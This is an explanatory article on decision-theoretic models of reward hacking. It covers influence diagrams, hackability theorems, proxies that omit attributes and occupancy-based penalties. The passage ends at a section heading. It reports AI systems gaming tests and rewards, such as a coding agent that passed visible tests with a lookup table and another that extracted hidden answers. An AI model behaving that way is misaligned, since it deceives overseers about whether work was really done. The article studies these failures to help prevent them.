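# Formal decision-theoretic models of reward hacking and value misspecification in AI systems

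## How does an influence diagram represent a decision and its objective?

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system scores well on the objective its designers set, but in a way that fails the purpose behind it. Designers can rarely write down everything they want, so they train or select the system for high scores on something a machine can measure, such as points in a game or the share of software tests a program passes. This measurable stand-in is the proxy objective. The intended objective is what the designers want to achieve, and it may never be available to the system in any form. An influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem, with separate symbols for what an agent chooses, what it does not choose and what it gains. AI safety researchers use these diagrams to work out, from the structure of a set-up, when a proxy objective will lead a system away from the intended one.

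*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents, which write, run and revise programs with little human help, on 30 programming tasks. For each task, the agent received a written specification and a set of visible tests, each of which exercised one feature on its own. A held-out set, which the agent did not see, combined the same features as a real user would, without adding requirements to the specification. One task was to build a C compiler. OpenAI's agent Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each input in the table and emitted code that wrote out the stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

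Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues did no training of their own, but AIDE, the search program that wrapped the agent and decided which draft to keep, ranked drafts by the visible tests. It therefore selected the table as the final answer, whatever had led Codex to write it.

Such behaviour can make measurements unreliable. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tried to estimate how long a software task, in human working time, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered neither figure robust. The rate of such behaviour differs greatly between models. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives figures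 from the security company Gray Swan that range from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

### Gaming, tampering, misgeneralisation and error

The compiler table is an instance of gaming, because the tests ran as designed but measured the wrong thing. An older example comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells it along with 25 other accounts of surprising AI behaviour. An agent trained on the game's score found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It circled there, on fire and crashing into other boats, and scored on average 20% more than human players without finishing the race.

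Unlike gaming, reward tampering changes the process that produces the agent's reward, whether that is the reward function, its inputs or the feedback that trains it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) makes this distinction explicitly. The broader term "reward hacking" covers both gaming and tampering. The taxonomy of coding behaviour in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) similarly separates code specialised to the visible tests from changes to the tests or their expected outputs. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol extract hidden source code that detailed the expected answer to a task. This is reward hacking but not tampering under this definition, because the model altered nothing.

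Misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward is right. Suppose designers reward an agent only for repairs that really work, but in every training project the shortest patch happens to be the correct one. The agent may learn to write short patches and keep writing them in a project that needs a long one. Applying the training reward to the new behaviour distinguishes this from gaming, because the short patch would score low, whereas the lookup table scores high.

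Honest error is hard to distinguish from gaming because a mistaken program can also score well. On SpecBench's database task, agents often wrote a separate handler for each type of query. One such program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the handlers could not share information when a query combined several features. Zhao and colleagues do not regard this as deliberate hacking, and they found it far more common than exploits like the table. Their measure, the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate, is large in both cases, so they had to read the programs to tell them apart.

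### Expected utility and the three kinds of node

Influence diagrams rest on expected utility, the standard rule of decision theory. A utility function U gives every possible outcome o a number, higher for better. If action a leads to outcome o with probability P(o | a), the expected utility of a is the average of those numbers weighted by their probabilities:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

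The rule is to take the action with the highest expected utility. Analysts used to draw such problems as decision trees, with a branch for every choice and every possible event, and the number of branches multiplies with each new variable. According to *Comment on influence diagram retrospective* (2006), analysts first used influence diagrams in 1973, to model political conflicts in the Persian Gulf and to measure the value of information that the US Defense Intelligence Agency collected. There were too many scenarios for a conventional decision tree. *Influence Diagrams* (Howard and Matheson, 2005), a reprint of a text that later authors cite as a 1984 work, presented the method as a formal description that computers can process and people without technical training can read.

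An influence diagram is a directed acyclic graph, meaning a set of nodes joined by arrows that never lead back to where they started. It has three kinds of node. Decision nodes, usually drawn as squares, represent the agent's choices. Utility nodes, usually diamonds, represent the numbers whose sum the agent maximises. All other nodes are chance nodes, drawn as circles.

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, illustrate this with a program that recommends how many calories a user should eat. The recommendation is the decision and the user's fitness is the utility. Fitness depends on the recommendation and on the user's physical activity, so both have arrows into it. The program cannot measure activity and has only a step count from a fitness tracker. The diagram therefore has an arrow from activity to step count, and a dotted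 arrow from step count to the recommendation. The dotted arrow, called an information link, shows what information the agent has when it decides. There is no information link from activity because the program must make its recommendation without observing it.

Each chance or utility node in the diagram has a table that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of its parents (the nodes with arrows into it). Decision nodes have no such table because the agent chooses their values. The agent's policy, written π, gives the probability of each choice for every combination of values that the information links supply, and it can depend on nothing else. If there are several decision nodes, the part of the policy that governs one of them is called its decision rule. Together, the tables and the policy determine the probability of everything in the diagram, and therefore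 the expected sum of the utility nodes. An optimal policy maximizes this expected sum.

### Why the arrows became causal

In an ordinary influence diagram, an arrow between two chance nodes need only mean that the probabilities of one depend on the other. An analyst can reverse such an arrow with Bayes' rule and get the same joint probabilities, so these arrows are not enough to predict the effects of an action. For example, either a burglar or a small earthquake can set off a burglar alarm. Someone who hears the alarm should think a burglary more likely, but not if they set it off by hand.

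In Judea Pearl's theory of causality, to intervene on a variable is to set its value from outside. The calculation replaces the variable's own probability table with the chosen value and leaves every other table unchanged. The intervention can then affect only the variable's descendants, the nodes reached by following the arrows from it. For example, setting off the alarm changes the probability that the security company calls but not the probability of a burglar. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) use this idea to decide how to draw a diagram. A directed path should lead from X to Y if and only if an outside intervention that changes X could affect Y.

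Decision analysts had already made a similar point. Heckerman (2013), in *A Decision-Based View of Causality*, a text from the 1990s posted online in 2013, argued that ordinary influence diagrams represent cause inadequately and introduced a special class called "causal influence diagrams". The companion work, *A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality* (2013), defines cause relative to a set of decisions, so an analyst need not find a causal explanation for every dependency in the problem. *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* describes a "canonical form" in which every variable that responds to the decisions is a deterministic function of its causes and an added "mapping variable". The mapping variable specifies what would happen under each choice and is not affected by the choice, so all the uncertainty about an action's effects is in variables that the action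 does not change.

Earlier work often required arrows to be causal only downstream of decisions, but the AI safety literature uses a stricter convention. In a causal influence diagram (CID), as Everitt, Ortega and colleagues define it, arrows into chance and utility nodes represent causal influence everywhere in the graph, and arrows into decision nodes represent information available to the decision-maker.

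### A coding agent with two options

Suppose a coding agent must fix a faulty program and can either attempt a real repair or special-case the tests. A real repair works with probability 0.7, and it passes the tests if and only if it works. Special-casing means writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. It passes with probability 0.95 but never produces a working program.

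The diagram needs one decision node, A, with the values "repair" and "special-case", and two chance nodes, W for whether the program works and T for whether the tests pass. Arrows run from A to W, from A to T and from W to T. The direct arrow from A to T is the problem because it lets the agent affect the test results without making the program work. A further node, for the task description, has an information link into A. The description is the same in every run, so it does not affect the calculations.

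In the table for W, the program works with probability 0.7 after "repair" and 0 after "special-case". In the table for T, the tests pass with probability 1 after a repair that works, 0 after a repair that does not, and 0.95 after special-casing. The proxy utility is 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise, so its node has T as its parent. The intended utility is 1 if the program works and 0 otherwise, so its node has W as its parent.

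| Action | Expected proxy utility | Expected intended utility |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Special-case the tests | 0.95 | 0 |

An agent that maximises the proxy special-cases the tests, while one that maximises the intended objective repairs the program. If a policy repairs the program with probability q and special-cases the tests otherwise, its expected proxy utility is 0.95 − 0.25q and its expected intended utility is 0.7q. Lowering q therefore raises the expected proxy utility but reduces the chance of a working program.

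The use of two diagrams with one utility node each matters because an agent with both nodes in a single diagram would maximise their sum. That sum is 1.4 for repair and 0.95 for special-casing, so the agent would choose repair and the problem would disappear. The designers' difficulty is that they cannot supply the second node.

The action that maximises the proxy depends on the diagram's numerical values as well as its arrows. If the agent could repair the program with probability 0.96, it would maximise the proxy by repairing it, with no change to the tests. On SpecBench, more capable models also had smaller gaps between visible and held-out scores, though even the strongest had some gap.

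An information link can also change the best policy. Suppose half of all faults are easy and can always be repaired, while the other half are hard and a repair succeeds with probability 0.4, so the average is still 0.7. With an information link from difficulty to A, the best policy for the proxy is to repair the easy faults, which passes the tests with probability 1 rather than 0.95, and special-case the hard ones, which passes with probability 0.95 rather than 0.4. This policy passes the tests with probability 0.975 but delivers a working program only half the time, and checking only its work on easy faults would not reveal the problem.

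### Decisions over time

Most agents act many times in succession, and are usually modeled with a Markov decision process (MDP). This is the framework behind reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. At each time step t, the environment is in a state Sₜ, the agent takes an action Aₜ, and the next state depends only on Sₜ and Aₜ. Each state yields a reward Rₜ. For a coding agent, the state might be the contents of the project, the action an edit, and the reward the result of a test run.

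Everitt, Kumar and colleagues represent a Markov decision process as an influence diagram. States become chance nodes, actions become decision nodes and rewards become utility nodes. Solid arrows lead from Sₜ and Aₜ to the next state and from Sₜ to Rₜ, and an information link leads from Sₜ to Aₜ. This pattern repeats at every time step. If the agent knows how states change and which states give reward, it can act optimally based on the current state alone.

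An agent often does not know which states are rewarded. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues use a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around, and the reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks. Suppose the agent is unsure which of the two objects increases the reward. The diagram represents this unknown with a hidden parameter, Θᴿ, which has a probability for each possibility. Θᴿ has an arrow into every reward, so that Rₜ = R(Sₜ; Θᴿ), but no information link to any action. The agent can learn about it only indirectly. For example, if it pushes a diamond into the goal area and the reward goes up, diamonds probably increase the reward. The diagram therefore needs extra information links from past states, actions and rewards to later actions.

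In this standard form, the reward parameter Θᴿ is fixed and actions cannot influence it, so an agent can game its reward function but cannot rewrite it. A model of that kind of tampering must let actions influence Θᴿ.

### Treating a system as if it maximised utility

An influence diagram can assign a utility to a system that has no internal quantity labelled "utility". Everitt, Kumar and colleagues call the agent's utility "a kind of fiction". After offline training, the system's parameters are frozen and it receives no reward, yet it may still act as if it were maximising the reward it had in training. They adopt what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, in which treating a system as an agent with a goal is justified to the extent that doing so predicts its behaviour.

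The stance also does not specify where the agent begins and ends. In the compiler case, Codex and the AIDE search loop together are the best candidate for a maximiser of the visible score, since Codex produced both drafts and AIDE chose between them. How well the assumption fits trained models is an empirical question, and Everitt, Kumar and colleagues concede that it hides some problems, including the limits of a system's reasoning and inputs an adversary designed to confuse it.

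This representation also determines which failures a diagram can explain. Gaming appears as a utility node that depends on the wrong variable, and tampering as a path from the agent's actions to the process that computes its reward. An honest error may simply be a bad outcome at a chance node, like the three repairs in ten that fail. Misgeneralisation is harder to represent because the utility node is correct but the system does not act as if it were maximising that utility. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues therefore limit their analysis to what Hubinger and colleagues (2019) named outer alignment, which concerns the training process and its objective. They set aside inner alignment, which concerns the goals of the model that training produces.

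## When does maximising an imperfect objective make the real outcome worse?

In the coding example, special-casing scored higher than repair because of the particular probabilities in the tables. Researchers have looked for general conditions under which a higher proxy score means a worse result. Their answers differ partly because they measure "worse" against different baselines: any other policy, the state of the world before the agent acted, what an ordinary policy would have achieved, or the best possible result.

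### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare policies two at a time. They fix an environment and a set of policies, and write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected total of each of two rewards under policy π, with later rewards discounted. The two reward functions are hackable if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

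J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Otherwise they are unhackable. In practice, one is the proxy and the other is the intended reward, which this literature usually calls the "true reward". An unhackable proxy may still give equal value to two policies that the intended reward values differently.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) gives a small example of a hackable pair. A robot can carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug, and the proxy counts the cells where a sensor detects no dirt. Over 20 random layouts, a hand-written policy that hid the dirt averaged 24.0 on the proxy and 0 on the intended reward, while one that carried it to the bin averaged 23.9 and 3.6. An agent that Osei trained on the proxy in a single layout ended with 23 on the proxy and 0 on the intended reward.

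A reward can leave something out and still be unhackable. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot chooses which of three rooms to clean, any number of them, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, because the kitchen can cancel out a difference in the other two rooms but not reverse it. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which the owner values twice as much.

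This example assumes that the robot follows a fixed plan. If it can also choose at random, even the first proxy is hackable. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy reward and 1 on the owner's reward. If it instead cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing, it earns 0.5 on both, so the proxy reward rises while the owner's reward falls.

The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalises this to any set of policies that contains an open set. Roughly, this means that the set includes some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities differ only slightly from it. If two rewards are unhackable on such a set, either at least one is trivial, meaning that every policy in the set gets the same value, or they are equivalent, meaning that they rank the policies in the same order. The set of all stochastic policies contains an open set, so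 the theorem covers it in any environment with finitely many states and actions. The coding agent whose repairs succeed with probability 0.96 is a case of equivalence, since its proxy and its intended utility both rise with the probability of choosing repair.

Summaries often omit part of this condition. Even the paper's abstract mentions only the case where one reward is constant. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes an unhackable proxy as a multiple of the true reward. This is too narrow, because adding the same constant to every reward also leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. So does potential shaping, which adds a bonus on entering a state and subtracts it on leaving.

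The theorem holds because expected reward is linear in a policy's visit counts, the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. Policies with equal value under one reward therefore lie on a flat surface in the space of visit counts. If the surfaces for two rewards are not parallel, some direction raises one reward and lowers the other, and a small enough step in that direction stays within an open set. If the surfaces are parallel, the two rewards increase either in the same direction, which makes them equivalent, or in opposite directions, which makes them hackable.

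A finite set, such as the set of all deterministic policies, may have no policy at the end of that small step. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse and colleagues show that on finite sets a non-trivial proxy can be unhackable without being equivalent to the intended reward. Their proof gradually changes the intended reward into its opposite. Two policies must tie before their ranking reverses, and the reward at the first such tie is the proxy they need. They require only that two policies in the set have different visit counts, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that the visit counts must also not all lie on one line. With just two policies, for example, a second reward can only rank them the same way, the opposite way or equally, so it is equivalent, hackable or trivial.

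*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also extends the theory to agents that have the right reward but a wrong model of what their actions do. On large policy sets, nearly every such error reverses the ranking of some pair of policies. On finite policy sets, the conditions that guarantee an unhackable proxy do not guarantee a safe model.

The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that score almost as well as possible on the proxy, because the set of such policies also contains an open set. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. They recommend using these rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment.

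However, a hackable pair does not always lead to harm. The best policies for the attic-and-bedroom proxy clean both rooms, which is worth at least 2 of a possible 3 to the owner. The definition also counts policies with low proxy reward and high intended reward that training would never find. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They acknowledge that their definition is "arguably too strict" and that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. Predicting harm requires a model that includes more about the world or the policies that training is likely to reach.

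### Proxies that leave something out

The cleaning robot could clean all three rooms, so cleaning one did not prevent it from cleaning another. Now suppose an agent divides 12 units of a resource among three attributes, a, b and c. The intended utility is √a + √b + √c, so each attribute has diminishing returns, but the proxy is only √a + √b. The agent starts at (2, 2, 8) and moves resources from c to a and b in equal steps.

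| Allocation (a, b, c) | Proxy utility | Intended utility |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 8) | 2.83 | 5.66 |
| (4, 4, 4) | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| (5.56, 5.56, 0.89) | 4.71 | 5.66 |
| (6, 6, 0) | 4.90 | 4.90 |

The proxy rises throughout, but the intended utility peaks at (4, 4, 4) and falls below its starting value once a and b each exceed about 5.56. Someone who checked the results only up to the peak would conclude that the proxy was good.

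Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse a general version of this problem. The world has L attributes, and the intended utility increases with each of them. A constraint limits which combinations are feasible, and each attribute has a lowest possible value. The proxy depends on fewer than L attributes. They first prove that if the agent's optimisation settles at some state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum there. If one were above its minimum, the agent could reduce it and use the resulting slack in the constraint to raise an attribute the proxy includes.

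That need not be bad for the designers. In the example, c cannot fall below zero, so the intended utility is still 4.90 at the proxy's optimum. An agent that started at (0.5, 0.5, 11), where the intended utility is 4.73, would improve the outcome even if it maximised the proxy completely.

A second theorem gives two conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. First, for every utility level u, the feasible states with intended utility at least u must form a compact set, which loosely means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or undesirable. Second, at least one attribute missing from the proxy must be able to fall far enough. Then optimising any incomplete proxy eventually brings the intended utility below any chosen level. The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy utility among those with intended utility at least u. The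 agent can still increase the proxy utility from there by reducing a missing attribute, so the proxy's optimum must have intended utility below u.

Without the compactness condition, optimising a proxy may do no harm. If the intended utility were a + b + c and the proxy a + b, moving a unit from c to a would leave the intended utility unchanged, however low c could go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the condition holds if each attribute's marginal value relative to its cost falls towards zero as the attribute increases, given some further assumptions about the form of the utility and the constraint. They illustrate the result with a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Starting from a state with high diversity and well-being, a system that optimised any two of the four eventually reduced overall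 utility.

They also study two remedies. One is to hold the missing attributes fixed. In the three-attribute example this prevents the loss, but it also prevents any gain, because with c fixed at 8 the agent already has the best split of the other 4 units.

The other remedy is to revise the proxy as the world changes. At each point, the designers choose the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is marginal value divided by marginal cost. At (2, 2, 8) these are a and b, with a sensitivity of about 0.35 compared with 0.18 for c, so √a + √b is a good proxy at first. At (4, 4, 4) all three sensitivities are equal, and the designers should stop the agent or change the proxy. The two remedies can be combined by building the proxy from the most and least sensitive attributes and holding the rest fixed. This leads to the best state if the utility is concave and the constraint is convex.

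These results assume that the designers know the sensitivities. Revising the proxy also works only if the agent moves slowly enough for the designers to react and does not obstruct the revisions. Unless the agent is also assumed not to waste resources, switching it off immediately is the only choice that is safe in the worst case.

### Proxies that correlate with the intended reward

Designers usually choose a proxy because it correlates with what they want in the behaviour they have seen. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking relative to a base policy that represents this behaviour, such as typical human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. A proxy is r-correlated if it has a correlation r > 0 with the intended reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less intended reward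 than the base policy.

This definition excludes rewards that were never reasonable proxies, such as the negative of the intended reward, and it does not count mediocre results as hacking. It also gives a different result for the cleaning robot. If the base policy cleans each room with probability one half, it is worth 1.5 to the owner on average. The best policies for the attic-and-bedroom proxy are worth at least 2, so the proxy is not hackable in this sense. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the same test, describes it as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues, and proves that its method of correcting a proxy passes it.

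In the coding example, suppose the base policy attempts a real repair 90% of the time and special-cases the tests 10% of the time. Real repairs still succeed 70% of the time. The policy's programs then pass the tests 72.5% of the time and work 63% of the time, and the correlation between passing and working is about 0.80. A policy that optimises the proxy special-cases the tests every time, so none of its programs work. The correlation depended on the base policy rarely special-casing the tests.

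Laidlaw and colleagues prove a bound on how much can go wrong. Let G be the change in expected intended reward relative to the base policy, and let G̃ be the change in expected proxy reward, each measured in standard deviations under the base policy. Then

G ≥ (G̃ − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r.

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures of the two policies. An occupancy measure is the distribution of state-action pairs that a policy visits. The divergence is large when the new policy often visits pairs that the base policy rarely visits. The bound applies only if the base policy has some chance of visiting every pair that the new policy visits.

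The formula comes from splitting the proxy into a part proportional to the intended reward and an uncorrelated remainder with variance 1 − r². The new policy may have raised the proxy through the remainder alone, but the divergence limits how large that gain can be. With r = 0.8, χ² = 1 and a proxy gain of 0.9, the intended reward must rise by at least 0.375 standard deviations. With χ² = 4 and the same r and proxy gain, it could fall by as much as 0.375.

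This suggests training on the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √χ², with a smaller penalty when the correlation is stronger. At the penalty strength derived from the bound, the coding agent does not hack, because each percentage point of probability it moves from repair to special-casing raises the expected proxy reward by 0.0025 but the penalty by about 0.0086. It also does not improve, because moving towards repair lowers the proxy reward and incurs the penalty, so the base policy maximises the penalised objective. Laidlaw and colleagues state that their theorem rules out hacking but does not guarantee any gain.

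They tested the penalty in five environments:

- **Traffic:** The proxy is average speed and the intended reward is shorter total commuting time. Trained on the proxy alone, autonomous cars blocked motorway on-ramps so that traffic already on the road could move freely.
- **Pandemic control:** The proxy omits the political cost of some decisions about lockdowns.
- **Glucose control:** The proxy gives priority to the monetary cost of insulin over the patient's health.
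- **Language model:** A small reward model, trained on human preferences, is the proxy. A larger one takes the place of the intended reward.
- **Tomato watering:** The proxy also rewards a robot for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered.

The table gives the median intended reward over five training runs, with traffic and glucose in thousands. "Action KL" is the usual penalty in training language models from human feedback. It compares the probabilities of actions in each state and grows more slowly than χ² for behaviour that was rare under the base policy.

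| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Action KL | Occupancy χ² | Trained on intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

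Without a penalty, every policy did worse than its base policy, as the definition of hacking requires. The occupancy penalty prevented this in all five environments. In the glucose environment, a penalty on actions missed the problem because slightly smaller doses barely change the action probabilities but lead to very different glucose levels over time. For the language model, each response is a single action, so comparing policies by actions is the same as comparing them by occupancy, and the penalties differ only in whether they use KL or χ².

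These results would be hard to achieve in practice because the table uses the penalty strength that gave the best intended reward, which a designer could not normally measure. However, Laidlaw and colleagues found that the χ² and occupancy penalties also worked over a wider range of strengths. In the pandemic environment, the penalised policy recovered only a small part of the gap between the base policy and training on the intended reward. The choice of occupancy measure also mattered. In the traffic environment, a χ² penalty on states alone gave −2.18, worse than either penalty on actions.

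### Is reward hacking inevitable?

Two papers from 2026 argue that reward hacking, or a catastrophic form of it, follows from very general features of AI systems.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt an economic model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. The 1991 model showed that when a worker has several tasks, incentive pay shifts effort towards the tasks that are easy to measure. In Wang and Huang's version, the worker is an AI agent and the tasks are dimensions of quality. They assume that quality has at least two dimensions, evaluation has fewer dimensions than quality, the agent responds to evaluation, and the agent's resources are finite. They conclude that, whatever the training method, the agent will put less effort than the designers would want into every dimension the evaluation does not cover.

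Besides the axioms, the proof assumes that the agent behaves as if it maximised a weighted sum of the quality dimensions, with diminishing returns to effort in each. For a dimension that the evaluation covers, the weight is λr + (1 − λ)w, where r is the evaluation's weight and w is the designers' own. For any other dimension, it is (1 − λ)w. The proof also assumes that λ, called the alignment gap, lies strictly between 0 and 1, so it does not show that a gap exists. If λ were 0, the agent would share the designers' priorities and there would be no distortion.

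An evaluation can have fewer dimensions than quality does and still score every aspect of it. A single overall grade has one dimension, but it could in principle combine every aspect of quality with exactly the right weights. Such a grade satisfies the second axiom and causes no distortion. It may be impossible to build for most real tasks, but that depends on the tasks and the people who grade them, and doesn't follow from evaluation being finite.

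The result also measures the agent's work against the best possible allocation of effort, not against what the designers had before, so "hacking" in this model includes any shortfall from perfect priorities. In the three-attribute example with λ = 0.5 and every r and w equal to 1, the agent chooses about (5.33, 5.33, 1.33). It neglects c, as the theorem predicts, and the intended utility is 5.77, which is below the maximum of 6 but above the 5.66 at the start.

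Wang and Huang add a fifth axiom for agents that use tools, under which the number of quality dimensions grows with the number of pairs of tools. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give at least 55 dimensions and 20 tools give at least 210. An evaluation that covers four dimensions per tool would then cover at most 73% of the dimensions with 10 tools and at most 38% with 20. They infer that hacking becomes more severe without limit. They cite their first result for the claim that distortion increases as coverage falls, but that result shows only that some distortion exists. The size of the distortion also depends on how much the uncovered dimensions matter, and many interactions between tools may matter very little.

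The model's distortion index may be more useful. It is the agent's weight on a dimension divided by the designers' weight. Developers can calculate how strongly a reward model responds to, say, user satisfaction and compare this with how much they value it. If the reward model overweights satisfaction relative to accuracy, the index predicts flattery. Developers must know their own weights to make this comparison, and they can make it only for dimensions they have thought of.

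Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study much worse outcomes in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Their agent knows its environment and chooses the policy that maximises a fixed "consequentialist" proxy, which scores outcomes and not the actions that led to them. They measure, in bits, how much information the proxy carries about the intended reward. This quantity is a lower limit on the information the designers must supply. Under their conditions, a proxy that is safe for a sufficiently capable agent to maximise would need an impractically large number of bits.

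They define catastrophe using two baselines. The first is the value of the best policy anyone could choose without knowing anything about the environment or the intended reward. The second is the value that results when a capable agent maximises the best reward function anyone could choose with the same lack of knowledge. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two. For a coding agent that manages an energy grid, the first baseline is roughly the grid as people run it now, since an agent acting at random would be unlikely to get any change accepted. A capable agent pursuing an arbitrary goal could do far more damage.

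Such a threshold exists only if the first baseline is sufficiently higher than the second. Marklund and colleagues support this premise with informal examples, including a robot that falls over and lies still if untrained but rearranges the world if it is superintelligent and has a random goal. The premise is plausible for extremely capable agents, but it already contains much of the conclusion, because it amounts to saying that competently pursuing an arbitrary goal is worse than behaving uselessly. Someone who expects most arbitrary goals to have harmless optimal policies would reject it.

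The theorem's other assumptions also limit what it covers. The proxy must be independent of the environment given the intended reward, so designers cannot tailor it to loopholes they know of. This excludes designers who see a coding agent special-case its tests and write new tests in response. It also excludes the designers in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model who revise the proxy as the world changes. The theorem also assumes that the agent simply maximises the proxy, which an agent penalised for departing from a base policy does not do. Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount both avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes.

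## How can an agent's incentives be read from a diagram?

Most results on imperfect proxies require numbers, such as the correlation between two rewards or the marginal value of an attribute. Designers often lack those numbers but know which parts of a system can affect which others. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) defines four kinds of incentive and gives a test for each that uses only this knowledge, represented by the arrows of a causal influence diagram. The tests cover a single decision, which could be a prediction, a post recommendation, or the choice of a whole policy for a Markov decision process.

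### From probabilities to individual outcomes

Suppose a recommender shows a user one post, either neutral or polarising, and receives utility 1 if the user clicks and 0 otherwise. A neutral post leaves the user's opinion moderate and gets a click with probability 0.5. A polarising post polarises the user with probability 0.75. It then gets a click with probability 0.8 if the user is polarised and 0.4 if the user is still moderate, so its expected utility is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7. The best policy is therefore to show the polarising post. The diagram has arrows from the post to opinion, from the post to clicks, and from opinion to clicks.

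These probabilities describe users in general. To tell whether the recommender gains by changing opinions, we also need to know what would have happened to the same user with a different opinion. A structural causal influence model (SCIM) lets us work this out. It is a causal influence diagram in which every node also has an exogenous variable for factors outside the model. The exogenous variables are independent of each other and have known probabilities. Each node has a function that computes its value from its parents and its exogenous variable, except the decision, which has no function until the agent chooses a policy. The statistician Philip Dawid proposed a model of this kind in 2002.

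For the recommender, the exogenous variable behind opinion could be whether the user is susceptible, which has probability 0.75. A polarising post polarises only susceptible users. The exogenous variable behind clicks could be a whole number drawn uniformly from 1 to 10. A user clicks on a neutral post if the number is at most 5, whatever their opinion. A polarised user clicks on a polarising post if the number is at most 8, and a moderate user does so if it is at most 4. These functions reproduce the probabilities above, and they also determine how each user would react to either post.

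An intervention in a SCIM replaces a variable's function with a fixed value and leaves the exogenous variables unchanged. In a nested counterfactual, the fixed value is the result of a hypothetical decision. For example, we can ask whether a user would click on the polarising post if their opinion were what the neutral post would have produced. A susceptible user with the number 6 clicks on the polarising post, but would not have clicked if their opinion had stayed moderate.

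### Value of information

The other main example in *Agent Incentives* is a program that predicts the university grades of applicants. Its inputs are each applicant's gender and high school. Race affects which high school an applicant attends, the school affects their education, and their education affects their grade. The program's utility is its accuracy, which depends on the grade and the prediction. Gender's only arrow is an information link to the prediction, because gender does not affect grades in this example.

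The value of information, defined by Ronald Howard in 1966, is the increase in an agent's best achievable expected utility when it can observe a variable X. For the coding agent, an information link from the difficulty of the fault raised the best expected proxy utility from 0.95 to 0.975, so the value of that information was 0.025.

The test for this incentive uses d-separation, a rule for finding which variables can carry information about each other once we know the values of some others. It considers every path between two variables, including paths that go against the arrows. A set Z of known variables blocks a path if either of these holds:

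- The path contains a chain A → W → B or a fork A ← W → B, and W is in Z.
- The path contains a collider A → W ← B, and neither W nor any of its descendants is in Z.

If Z blocks every path between X and Y, it d-separates them, and they are independent given Z in every model with that graph. A burglar alarm that an earthquake can also set off is a collider. Burglaries and earthquakes are independent, but someone who has heard the alarm and then learns of an earthquake should think a burglary less likely.

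To test whether a diagram admits value of information for a variable X, an analyst first adds an information link from X to the decision if there is none. X cannot be a descendant of the decision, because the link would then create a cycle. The diagram admits value of information for X if and only if the decision and its other observations do not d-separate X from the utility nodes downstream of the decision. If they do, X is a nonrequisite observation, and the agent can ignore it without losing expected utility.

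High school passes this test because the path from it through education and grade to accuracy is open. Gender fails because its paths to accuracy are blocked. The prediction blocks the direct path. Another path runs from gender to the prediction, back along the information link to high school, and on to accuracy. The prediction is a collider on this path, so conditioning on it opens the path there, but conditioning on high school blocks it. Race also fails, because it is related to the grade only through high school, which the program already observes.

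### Response incentives

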